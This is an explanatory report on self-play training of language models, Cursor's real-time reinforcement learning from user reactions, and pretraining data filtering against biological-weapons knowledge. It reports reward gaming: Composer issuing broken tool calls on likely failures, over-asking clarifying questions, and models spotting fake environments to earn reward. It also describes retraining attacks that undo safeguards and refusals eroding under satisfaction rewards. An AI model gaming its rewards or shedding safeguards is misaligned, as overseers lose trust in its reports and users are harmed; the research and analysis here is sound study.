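Absolute Zero raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human questions scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B. From that version, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8. Training on tasks the model made itself therefore worked roughly as well as training on human ones, but the comparison doesn't show that it worked better.

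The starting model made a large difference. The coding version of Qwen began 3.6 points behind the general version in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead. Among the coding models, the gain grew from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to more than 13 points with 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 points from RL on human questions. Absolute Zero seems to work best when the model has already learned a lot about code from its corpus.

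R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 on mathematics tests. It also raised the model from 26.3 to 31.2 on general reasoning tests, although all the training questions were mathematical.

Language Self-Play performed about as well as RL on a human-made set of instructions. Its model won 40.6 percent of comparisons with the original model, against 40.9 percent for the version trained on the human-made set. The baseline is one third because ties count separately. But training started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so it was further from starting from zero than the other language models discussed here.

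J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. Its judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model whose developers used both people and AI to select its preference data. When Chu and colleagues left that judge unchanged, the scores still rose to 52.7 and 16.4, which is about 80 percent of the gain on checkable tasks and 60 percent of the gain on open-ended ones. Much of the apparent self-improvement may therefore come from a judge that other people had already trained.

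The table shows the human input that remained in each system, or what took its place:

| System | Corpus | Demonstrations | Tasks | Environment | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None | Go | Rules of Go | Rules of Go |
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens | 300,000 proof steps | About 1 million human problems, translated by a model | Lean | Lean |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Used by the base model | None added | Human questions | None needed | Human answers |
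| Absolute Zero | Used by the base model | None added | Written by the model | Python | Python |
| R-Zero | Used by the base model | None added | Written by the model | None needed | Majority vote |
| Language Self-Play | Used by the starting model | Used by the starting model | Written by the model | None needed | Ready-made reward model |
| J-Zero | Used by the base model | None added | Written by the model | None needed | Ready-made reward model, then retrained |

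Even where the table lists tasks as "written by the model", people wrote the prompt used to generate them. R-Zero's prompt, for example, specifies a competition problem that fewer than 30 percent of advanced high-school students could solve, and lists the fields of mathematics it could come from. The model can follow those instructions only because it was trained on text about competitions and high-school students.

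### Why self-play breaks down

AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks, but language models that set their own problems often stop improving after a few rounds and then get worse. In the R-Zero experiments, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round. The 4-billion-weight model improved for three rounds, then its performance dropped sharply in the fourth.

One cause is that the answers become less reliable. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check R-Zero's majority answers and found that accuracy fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third. The questions were getting harder, and ten answers from one model are likely to share the same mistakes. When most of the answers share a mistake, training rewards it and makes it more common. The rules of Go, by contrast, are equally reliable at every level of play.

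Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline. In a separate check, the 4-billion-weight model was still improving when fewer than half its majority answers were right, while the smallest model began to decline when about 70 percent of its majority answers were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that models trained only on their own output also lose variety and exaggerate their existing biases.

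*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss of variety in R-Zero. A score based on the range of word pairs in its questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. The score then recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long, and longer questions contain more different word pairs. The extra length also made the questions harder for the solver, so the challenger earned its reward for difficulty without writing problems that needed deeper reasoning.

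Kuba and colleagues had a similar problem. Some of their runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense", and with one reward model the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when no one had asked for code. They fixed this by having the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point scale for qualities such as clarity and whether the user would probably like the reply. They say training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The fix adds no new human data, but the ratings rely on what the original model learned about people's preferences from human text and feedback.

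Yu and colleagues brought human questions back in. They took 1 or 5 percent of a set of 232,000 questions from the web, or roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions. The challenger sees up to five of them as examples when it writes a new one, and the solver trains on both human and self-made questions. The results were best with the larger model:

| Training | Qwen3-4B average | Qwen3-8B average |
|---|---|---|
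| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, with all of them | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A few thousand human questions therefore helped both models, and with the 8-billion-weight model, 5 percent of the set worked slightly better than the full set. This fits Silver and Sutton's expectation that agents will need only a small amount of human data, if you don't count the corpus. Yu and colleagues also compare their method with SPICE, which keeps self-play varied by drawing questions from a large collection of documents. SPICE scored 51.4 with the smaller model and 55.4 with the larger one, so human text seems to help in much the same way.

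J-Zero is the best evidence so far that self-play can keep improving a model for longer without new human data. It was still improving after ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. J-Zero stopped improving after about three rounds when its judge was kept fixed. But ten rounds is a short run, and Chu and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

### Can an agent discover human conventions?

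Even if self-play never broke down, it could not teach a general agent everything it needs to know. A mathematical proof is valid whoever finds it, but the meaning of "dog", the form of a valid will and the polite way to refuse an invitation depend on human convention. Two agents playing together could develop a language and laws that might work well, but we would have no reason to expect them to match ours.

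For example, two agents rewarded for avoiding collisions while driving will learn to keep to the same side of the road. They are equally likely to settle on the left or the right, and they can't learn from further practice which side is correct in France. With 20 independent conventions like this, the chance of matching the human choice on all of them is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. AlphaGo Zero could benefit from moves that no person had ever played because the rules of Go still determined the winner, but a new form of contract invented by an agent is useless if no court will enforce it.

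An agent can learn conventions by dealing with people, which Silver, Sutton and Javed all count as experience. For example, an agent that drives in France will soon learn which side of the road to use. It may not need a vast number of corrections. Learning twenty yes-or-no conventions requires only 20 informative answers. Matching 1,000 words to 1,000 meanings would take at least about 8,500 yes-or-no answers (log₂ 1000!), a minimum far below the millions of games AlphaGo Zero played.

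I think the reply succeeds against the claim that only a corpus can teach conventions.

It works less well as a defence of full independence, because the agent has to get started somehow. A program that begins by producing random characters gives people no reason to keep talking to it, so it would get stuck as OpenAI's early web agents did. It could learn much faster by listening first, since a sentence contains far more information than a yes or no. But learning to predict what people will say next is very close to pretraining, even if the words come from conversation rather than a stored corpus.

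Some conventions also exist mainly in writing. To learn a country's tax law, an agent would have to read it or ask someone who had. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains an agent that reads human text through search. The agent writes its own questions, so nobody has to prepare a set of questions and answers. The paper reports that earlier self-play methods often do poorly on open-domain questions because they lack varied data and tools. A search agent could one day do without a fixed corpus, but it would still depend on what people have written.

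### Has anyone trained a general agent from scratch?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a general agent trained without human text. AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch but only played Go. Language models that set their own problems are more general, but they were first pretrained on human text. *LongZero* (October 2026) continues this line of research, aiming to improve reasoning over long texts from "zero data". Its review of the field describes two ways to reduce the need for curated data in RL, which comes after pretraining.

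Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab are both pursuing agents that learn mainly from experience, but neither appears to have shown a general one.

The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because developers have little commercial reason to try. An agent that started from random weights would need a great deal of training just to match a base model that anyone can download for free. Experiments that start from pretrained models can show how little human data a model needs after pretraining, but not whether it needed the pretraining corpus at all.

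## Do deployed agents keep learning from their own use?

Most deployed agents don't learn from their own use, at least not by changing their weights. The weights of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude change only when the developer releases a new version. The best-documented exception is Composer, Cursor's programming model, which Cursor has retrained on its users' reactions as often as every five hours.

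Systems like AlphaProof and R-Zero generated their own training data in a laboratory, where developers could test the result before anyone else used it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because of the freeze, the model that evaluators test is the one people use. A model that kept learning during use would gradually diverge from the one they tested. For example, a coding assistant that helped security researchers for six months could acquire much more knowledge of attacks than it had during evaluation, without anyone intending it.

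### How Cursor turns reactions into rewards

Cursor started with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains Tab's reward with a simplified version. The reward is 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing nothing whenever p is below 25 percent.

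The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users mainly benefited from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Composer does longer jobs, in which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Cursor trains it first in simulated coding sessions, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gives another reason to train on real sessions. The model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and it then tries tricks to earn a better reward.

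Cursor described its method, real-time RL, in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It turns their reactions into rewards, based for instance on whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up.
3. The training program adjusts the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
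5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the update is designed for attempts produced by the model being trained. Training on attempts from an older version is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

A kept edit is close to what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward, because it reflects what happened when someone tried to use the code. But it is a noisy signal, because a real request, unlike a simulated task, produces only one attempt. There is no group average to subtract, so a kept edit may only mean that the request was easy. Cursor needs large batches to average out differences in difficulty between requests.

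Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report that edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 percent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. They don't give the starting rates or the number of users. If users had kept 80 percent of edits before and the increase is relative, they would now keep about 82 percent. The first two measures are very similar to the rewards, so the gains are evidence that training improved what it rewarded, but not necessarily that the code got better.

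Real-time RL also has to start with a good model. Cassano says that people won't use a bad one, and without users there is no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied much of the infrastructure, called real-time RL "the cherry on top".

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One was to make a broken tool call on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with a broken call, so training made failures with valid calls less likely but did nothing to discourage broken ones, which became more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

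Tab can similarly avoid a penalty by showing nothing. Cursor wanted Tab to do this, but Composer's way of avoiding penalties was an unintended result of how Cursor cleaned its data.

The other trick Composer learned was to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward always favoured asking more questions, and without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor's developers saw in their monitoring that the editing rate was falling and changed the reward to stabilise it.

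Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in real-time RL but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That is a reasonable hope, but users' annoyance did not fix the problem with clarifying questions by itself, and staff had to notice the trend and rewrite the reward. Users are also unlikely to catch faults they can't see, such as a security hole in working code.

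### What happens when tasks take longer?

Most of Composer's users react within an hour of an edit. An agent that works in the background for several hours will get fewer reactions, though Jackson and colleagues expect each one to be clearer because the user is judging a finished result. But it is hard to work out which of the agent's many steps made that result good or bad. The textual hints that Cursor used for Composer 2.5 are little help when nobody knows which decision caused the failure.

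Cassano expects Cursor will also have to lengthen its update cycle. If a task takes eight hours and a new version comes out every five hours, the version that started the task is out of date by the time the user reacts. Waiting for long tasks to finish would keep the data current, but the model would learn more slowly.

### Does new learning erase old skills?

Khurram Javed told Sequoia Capital that Cursor's Tab and Composer do count as continual learning but are inefficient. Updating a whole model on a single example would cause catastrophic forgetting, and Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users. But someone who wants to teach their own copy of a model one specific thing has only one stream of data. Javed also doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what a shared model learns.

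Sutton calls this forgetting "totally curable". His proposed cure combines OaK's separate step sizes with continual backprop. He hopes to get the two working well together in the next couple of years, so the cure is still a prediction for large models.

Experiments with existing language models are partly encouraging. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared RL with training on demonstrations, using Llama and Qwen models and tasks that included arithmetic and general knowledge. RL caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. They traced the advantage to RL's use of data from the model's own current behaviour. Data from a slightly older version of the model also helped, so the benefit may extend to products that can't update after every conversation.

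*RL's Razor* (2025) found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. Suppose a model answers correctly in style A 30 percent of the time and in style B 1 percent of the time, and is otherwise wrong. These two results are equally accurate:

| | Style A | Style B | Wrong | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 1% | 69% | 0 |
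| After demonstrations in style B | 1% | 97% | 2% | 3.4 |
| After RL | 95% | 3% | 2% | 2.1 |

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which multiplies each original probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new one and sums the results. RL moves the model less because it mostly reinforces correct answers that the model already gives. But training on demonstrations chosen to minimize the distance caused even less forgetting than RL did, so RL itself isn't essential.

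Later results are less encouraging. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that many tests use datasets much older than the model, so the model may have been pretrained on them. On newer and less familiar tasks, models trained with RL still forgot earlier tasks badly. These newer tasks are closer to what a deployed agent would need to learn, such as how to use a software library released after its training.

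In the *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) experiments, a model gradually lost its ability to follow some of the instructions its training method relied on, and the training score eventually fell to zero in every run. A penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the collapse, but the extra training this allowed hardly improved final performance. Other researchers mix old material with new. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updates a deployed agent's weights while also training on its past experience. *TSRL* (2026) combines expert demonstrations with RL and reports less forgetting than the methods it was compared with. Researchers can now reduce forgetting considerably, but nobody has shown that a large model can learn for months in ordinary use without forgetting.

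### Privacy and manipulation

Even if forgetting were solved, developers would still have to decide whose data a shared model should learn from. *Continual Learning in Token Space* lists privacy among the reasons that weight updates are impractical when millions of people each generate their own data. If a company's private code went into an update, for example, traces of it could end up in a model that its competitors use. Keeping a separate model for each user would avoid this. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) studies models small enough to adapt on a laptop, where the data can stay private. But each model learns from only one person's data, so it can't rely on large batches like Cursor's to limit forgetting.

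Users could also teach a model to behave badly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* warns that if a model updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Pooling feedback makes it harder for one person to teach a model bad behavior, but not for a large group.

Training on user satisfaction can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody attacks it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of users who object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals. Many of them are, so the model learns to give in. The reward can't correct this when a user is lying, because someone who lied to get malware is as satisfied with it as a genuine tester.

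Tests before each update should catch sudden changes, but they could miss slow ones. A model updated every five hours could go through 144 versions in 30 days. If each version refused harmful requests 0.1 percent less often than the one before, no comparison between consecutive versions would look alarming, yet refusals would fall by 13 percent over the month. Developers can guard against this by comparing every version with the one that evaluators originally tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping logs of what a model has learned and limiting how far it can drift from that version before it needs a new evaluation. But expert testing of whether a model can help with something like biological weapons would be hard to fit into a five-hour cycle.

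### Notes instead of new weights

An agent can also carry information from one task to the next in notes. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, it reads the name from its context, the text it receives before it answers, and its weights stay the same. If a note turns out to be harmful, someone can delete it, but nobody can reliably remove one lesson from a model's weights.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. That seems plausible for facts and preferences, such as a team's coding conventions. Javed accepts that some learning can happen this way but thinks an agent also needs to change its weights. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Written instructions to watch their feet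 would not give them that skill.

Test results can blur the difference between keeping records and updating weights. AI Engineer notes that the first version of the Continual Learning Bench tested saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, but no methods that update weights, so a good score shows that an agent uses its records well. Some researchers are trying to turn such records into lasting skills. *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes a research system, not a product, in which a model rewrites new information as training material and trains on it. RL rewards the rewrites that most improve the model's later performance.

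As far as the companies have disclosed, the leading general assistants rely on context and memory between releases. The companies may use feedback from conversations to train the next version, but they can test it before release. Cursor has updated the weights of Tab and Composer from live use, and was exploring versions for particular organisations. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and it isn't clear whether real-time RL has continued since.

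Even with fixed weights, a model that has six months of notes may act differently than it did when evaluators tested it with none. But evaluators can copy the notes, test the model with and without them, and erase them if necessary.

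## How well does filtering the pretraining corpus work?

Filtering can keep a small model largely ignorant of one subject without making it noticeably worse at others, and further training undoes it much more slowly than it undoes other safeguards. But a filtered model can still use information given in its prompt, and someone with the weights and the right text can teach it the missing subject with few resources. None of the main experiments applied RL to a filtered model.

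### Why filter at all?

Most safeguards don't remove knowledge from a model. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but people can often still extract the information with a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") or a little extra training. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model. One method, RMU, trains the model until text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's processing whenever the subject comes up.

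O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training are enough to undo the existing methods of protection, even when the training text is unrelated to the protected subject. When they trained a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly wore off.

Filtering removes unwanted text before the model can learn from it. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of research it helped conduct, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help in making one, even if it never refuses a request.

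Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests and replies. It loses that control when it releases the weights, and it can't recall them.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues tried to filter out biology related to biological weapons. They used the background knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam, as a stand-in for the dangerous information itself. The exam comes with two sets of scientific papers, and they used the 24,453 on its subjects as examples of what to remove and the 66,360 on general biology as examples of what to keep.

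Their filter has two stages:

1. A word list flags documents. A language model picked technical terms out of 15,231 of the papers, and O'Brien and colleagues kept 6,178 that were distinctive enough of the subject. The filter flags any document with at least two of them.
2. A classifier, which is a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to be on the subject. The filter removes those above a chosen threshold.

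The word list flagged 8.42 percent of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million. For their main experiments, O'Brien and colleagues removed all of these without using the classifier. Their "strong" filter did the same to the mid-training data, removing 9.36 percent of it. Their "weak" filter used the classifier on the mid-training data and removed 4.96 percent.

Most of the 35 million documents were probably harmless. The list includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Another version of the filter removed a flagged document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be on the subject, and it removed just 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. By that standard, about nine in ten of the documents removed in the main experiments didn't need to be. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much so that they would miss as little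 as possible.

Even when the classifier checked both the pretraining and mid-training data, the whole filtering process, including building the filter, took only 0.83 percent as much compute as training the model.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They repeated some documents in the filtered data to reach the same total. Training was otherwise the same, so any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the filter.

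| Model | Biology exam, multiple choice | Biology exam, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent on either version of the exam. When the options are hidden, the model has to judge each possible answer separately, and the filtered models did about as badly as guessing. When the options were shown, the model trained on weakly filtered data still scored 9 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model.

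Some of the remaining lead may come from exam technique. On the original exam, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, but the remaining questions may still contain subtler clues. They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower because they were less used to multiple-choice exams. Extra practice with the format raised the filtered and unfiltered models by about 2 points each, so the gap between them stayed the same.

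The bigger caveat is that the unfiltered model was also weak in biology. It scored 43.0 percent on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 64.6 percent on the same questions. The same filter might leave more biology knowledge in a stronger model.

### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues next simulated an attacker who has the weights by training the models on the exam's own collection of papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Models protected only by circuit breaking soon scored as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models improved too, but still scored noticeably lower. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resists more than ten times as much retraining as the earlier methods.

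The University of Oxford's announcement quotes Casper saying the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, since the scores rose. EleutherAI describes the filter as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-proof, and doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

Those 300 million tokens are only about 1/1,800 of the tokens the model was trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such retraining run costs about $50 in computing time. They interpret the Deep Ignorance results as showing that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the filter for under $100.

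O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle is the dataset, and note that WMDP's datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make. I find this only partly convincing, because that sum also paid for the exam questions, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. Dangerous material would be harder to collect than these stand-in papers, but nobody has measured how much harder, or how much of it an attacker would need.

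O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the mid-training data, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the exam scores, perhaps because the model grew familiar with the vocabulary. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which targeted medical knowledge, had more success. It alternated normal pretraining on filtered text with steps that adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With a billion-weight model, it took over 20 times as many tokens of retraining as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers.

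### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering limits what a model learns in pretraining, but the model can still use information in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of the biology papers. The filtered models did little better than chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

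Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model whenever the subject comes up, regardless of where the information came from. A filtered model with circuit breaking lacked the knowledge and struggled to use the abstract. But retraining easily removes circuit breaking, and none of the defences worked when O'Brien and colleagues combined retraining with supplied abstracts.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that appears in its prompt, which is a serious weakness if the model can search the web. This could also be useful. EleutherAI suggests that a company could filter its model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. That wouldn't work with open weights, because the company no longer controls what goes into the prompt.

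### Knowledge and propensity

Filtering seems to work much less well on a model's propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse or go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested two chat models with 1.7 billion weights that Maini and colleagues had built, one of them on a corpus without toxic and harmful text. They scored how far each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 (not at all) to 1:

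| Situation | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Prompt with examples of a model complying | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| After retraining all the weights to comply | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| After a lighter form of retraining | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model behaved perfectly when nobody tried to change its behaviour. When somebody did, it performed no better than the unfiltered model, and it performed worse if the prompt contained examples.

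Maini and colleagues suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true only of propensities, such as being rude or obliging. A particular scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents can leave the model without it. Propensities take no special knowledge. A model can pick up rudeness from a handful of examples, using words it has seen in thousands of harmless documents.

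That explanation fits the results, but the results come from two small models, and O'Brien and colleagues offer the explanation as speculation. It also leaves some cases in between. For example, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) suggest removing papers about how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work. (This is a different Chen from the one who led *Retaining by Doing*.) They hope this would make models both less able and less inclined to do these things. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, it is more likely to reduce the ability than the inclination. Other researchers would rather add text about well-behaved AI than remove text about badly behaved AI.

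### Filtering one token at a time

Removing whole documents is crude. If a news report about a drought includes one sentence about disease, the filter has to either keep that sentence or throw away the whole report. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects, such as biology.

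Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "After lunch the nurse inserted the catheter", and a classifier marks the last three words as medical. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of dealing with them:

- With masking, the model reads the three words but the update skips them, so the model never practises predicting them.
- With removal, a special marker also replaces the words, so the model never sees them.

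Masking keeps the sentence readable, which helps the model learn from the rest of it. But the model still reads the medical words as context for the words that follow, and may learn from them that way.

The classifier has to read the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. To get labelled examples, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They found about 600 features that respond to medical text and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier on these labels, which takes much less compute to run.

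Token filtering damaged knowledge of biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, scores on two medical exams fell to about chance, while scores in other sciences and the humanities held up. On ordinary health questions, the model with token filtering was correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one of its answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

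A model that says this with confidence is also dangerous, so developers would still want it to decline. Document filtering made that harder to teach. After refusal training, the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing notably more of other requests. Rathi and Radford think this model learned to recognise words it had never been trained on, which is easier than judging whether a familiar sentence is toxic. But such a model can't easily tell one missing subject from another, and it struggled, for example, to separate neurology from infectious disease.

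### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that removing tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. They measured how well the filtered models predicted medical text and calculated that an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

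Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of weights. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in size. This means that on medical text, their filtered model with 1.8 billion weights was about as good as an unfiltered model with 21 million. With document filtering instead, it was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

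The 7,000-fold slowdown is somewhat uncertain because it seems to rely on extending the trend to models smaller than any they trained. Their smallest model had 61 million weights and, by the same reasoning, used about 1/870 of the compute of the largest. The gap between the two methods is large enough that this uncertainty hardly matters for the comparison.

The 7,000-fold slowdown also overstates how much harder it is to put the knowledge back. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical papers, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as a model unlearned with RMU. The token-masking model needed 3 times as many, and the token-removal model needed 13 times as many. So token removal looks more than 200 times better than document filtering when measured by slowdown, but only about 9 times better when measured by how many tokens of medical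 papers an attacker would need.

### Does filtering work better on larger models?

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown grew with the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues found something similar in protein language models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a protein's chain of amino acids. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. As the filtered models grew, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations, but on viral proteins they improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models did (with a wide margin of error), compared with 99 percent as much on other proteins. The filter's effect grew with scale mostly because the unfiltered models kept learning from data that the filtered ones didn't have.

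Retraining the filtered protein models also cost more as they got larger, but even the largest recovered its lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

All of these models are tiny by current standards, and the trend could reverse in larger ones. Rathi and Radford warn that a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through a filter. In their experiments, even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more harmless text, so the model needs more training to do well on everything else.

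### What the developers do

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier, from a simple list of names to a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompted model did best on test documents but needed too much compute to run on a whole corpus, so they chose a much smaller model that had been nearly as accurate.

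Filtering had a modest effect. In a medium-sized model, it lowered accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, when guessing would score 25 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance. Scores in general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly.

They tried to improve the filter by having the more accurate Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents that the small classifier flagged. But models trained on the result did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. A classifier's score on a test set is therefore no substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing it. Anthropic has since come to doubt that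 filtering is the right approach for chemical and biological weapons.

Several other developers say they filter for safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as Anthropic, but none of the companies explains in those statements precisely what it removed, how much, or what difference the filtering made. The makers of two open biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, say more specifically that they left out certain viral genomes or proteins.

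Outsiders can learn very little about what a model knows from a general statement about filtering. OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 mentions "safety classifiers" that reduce harmful or sensitive content in the training data, and gives sexual material involving minors as an example. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of one model in that family with OpenAI's screening of biological requests turned off. The model was highly capable on every biology and biosecurity benchmark SecureBio used, so whatever filtering OpenAI did had not left it ignorant of biology.

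### Who loses the knowledge?

Filtering biology out of the training data has a drawback, because doctors and researchers lose access to the model's dual-use knowledge along with everyone else. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a full version. The company could make the full version by training the filtered model on the missing material instead of starting from scratch.

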